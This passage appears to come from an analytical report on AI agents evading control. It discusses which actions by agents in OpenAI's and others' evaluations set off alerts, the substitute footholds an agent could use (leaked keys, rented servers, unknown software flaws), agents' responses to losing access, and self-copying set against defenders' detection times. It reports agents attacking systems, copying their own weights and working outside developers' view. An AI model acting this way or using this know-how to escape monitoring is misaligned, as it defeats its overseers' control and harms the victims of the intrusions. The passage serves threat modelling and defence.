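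OpenAI's experience supports the idea that searching and forcing a way in tend to set off alerts. All three alerts in its report came from what the agents did to OpenAI's own systems, and the report describes none from their use of the container on Modal. An agent with enough compute elsewhere can do much of its work without its developer seeing it.

But an alert counts towards d only if it leads somebody to stop the agents, and OpenAI didn't stop the evaluation for good until after the third alert. So d was well below the value you would get by counting every alert.

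The substitutes are also easier to trace or withdraw than an anonymous endpoint. The company that issued a leaked key can see where somebody used it and cancel it without waiting for the owner. A rented server is tied to a customer record and a payment. An agent that uses an unknown software flaw risks revealing it to people who can fix it, as happened when OpenAI reported the agents' discoveries to Artifactory's maker. An agent forced from an open endpoint to any of these substitutes still has a foothold, but its developer and victims have a better chance of finding it.

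Evidence on what agents do when they lose access is limited. Wijk and colleagues found that when Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, one of those still running took the error message to mean that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. Another posted on the message board that a token had stopped working. Most of the agents that had led the attack were no longer running by then, so this is weak evidence of how a full-strength group would have responded. But it suggests that agents don't always switch to a substitute immediately, even when they have used several before.

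The value of a delay depends on how quickly defenders can use it. Air and colleagues' agents needed 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy, whereas organisations took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a report from the security company Mandiant that the paper cites. Each copy involved transferring the model's files, about 119 gigabytes for the larger model, and starting a new model server on the target. Both steps could reveal the intrusion, but they are routine on a machine-learning cluster. Delaying an agent by a day would matter little to a victim that takes ten days to detect it, but much more to an AI developer that reads its agents' reasoning as they work and can stop them within hours.
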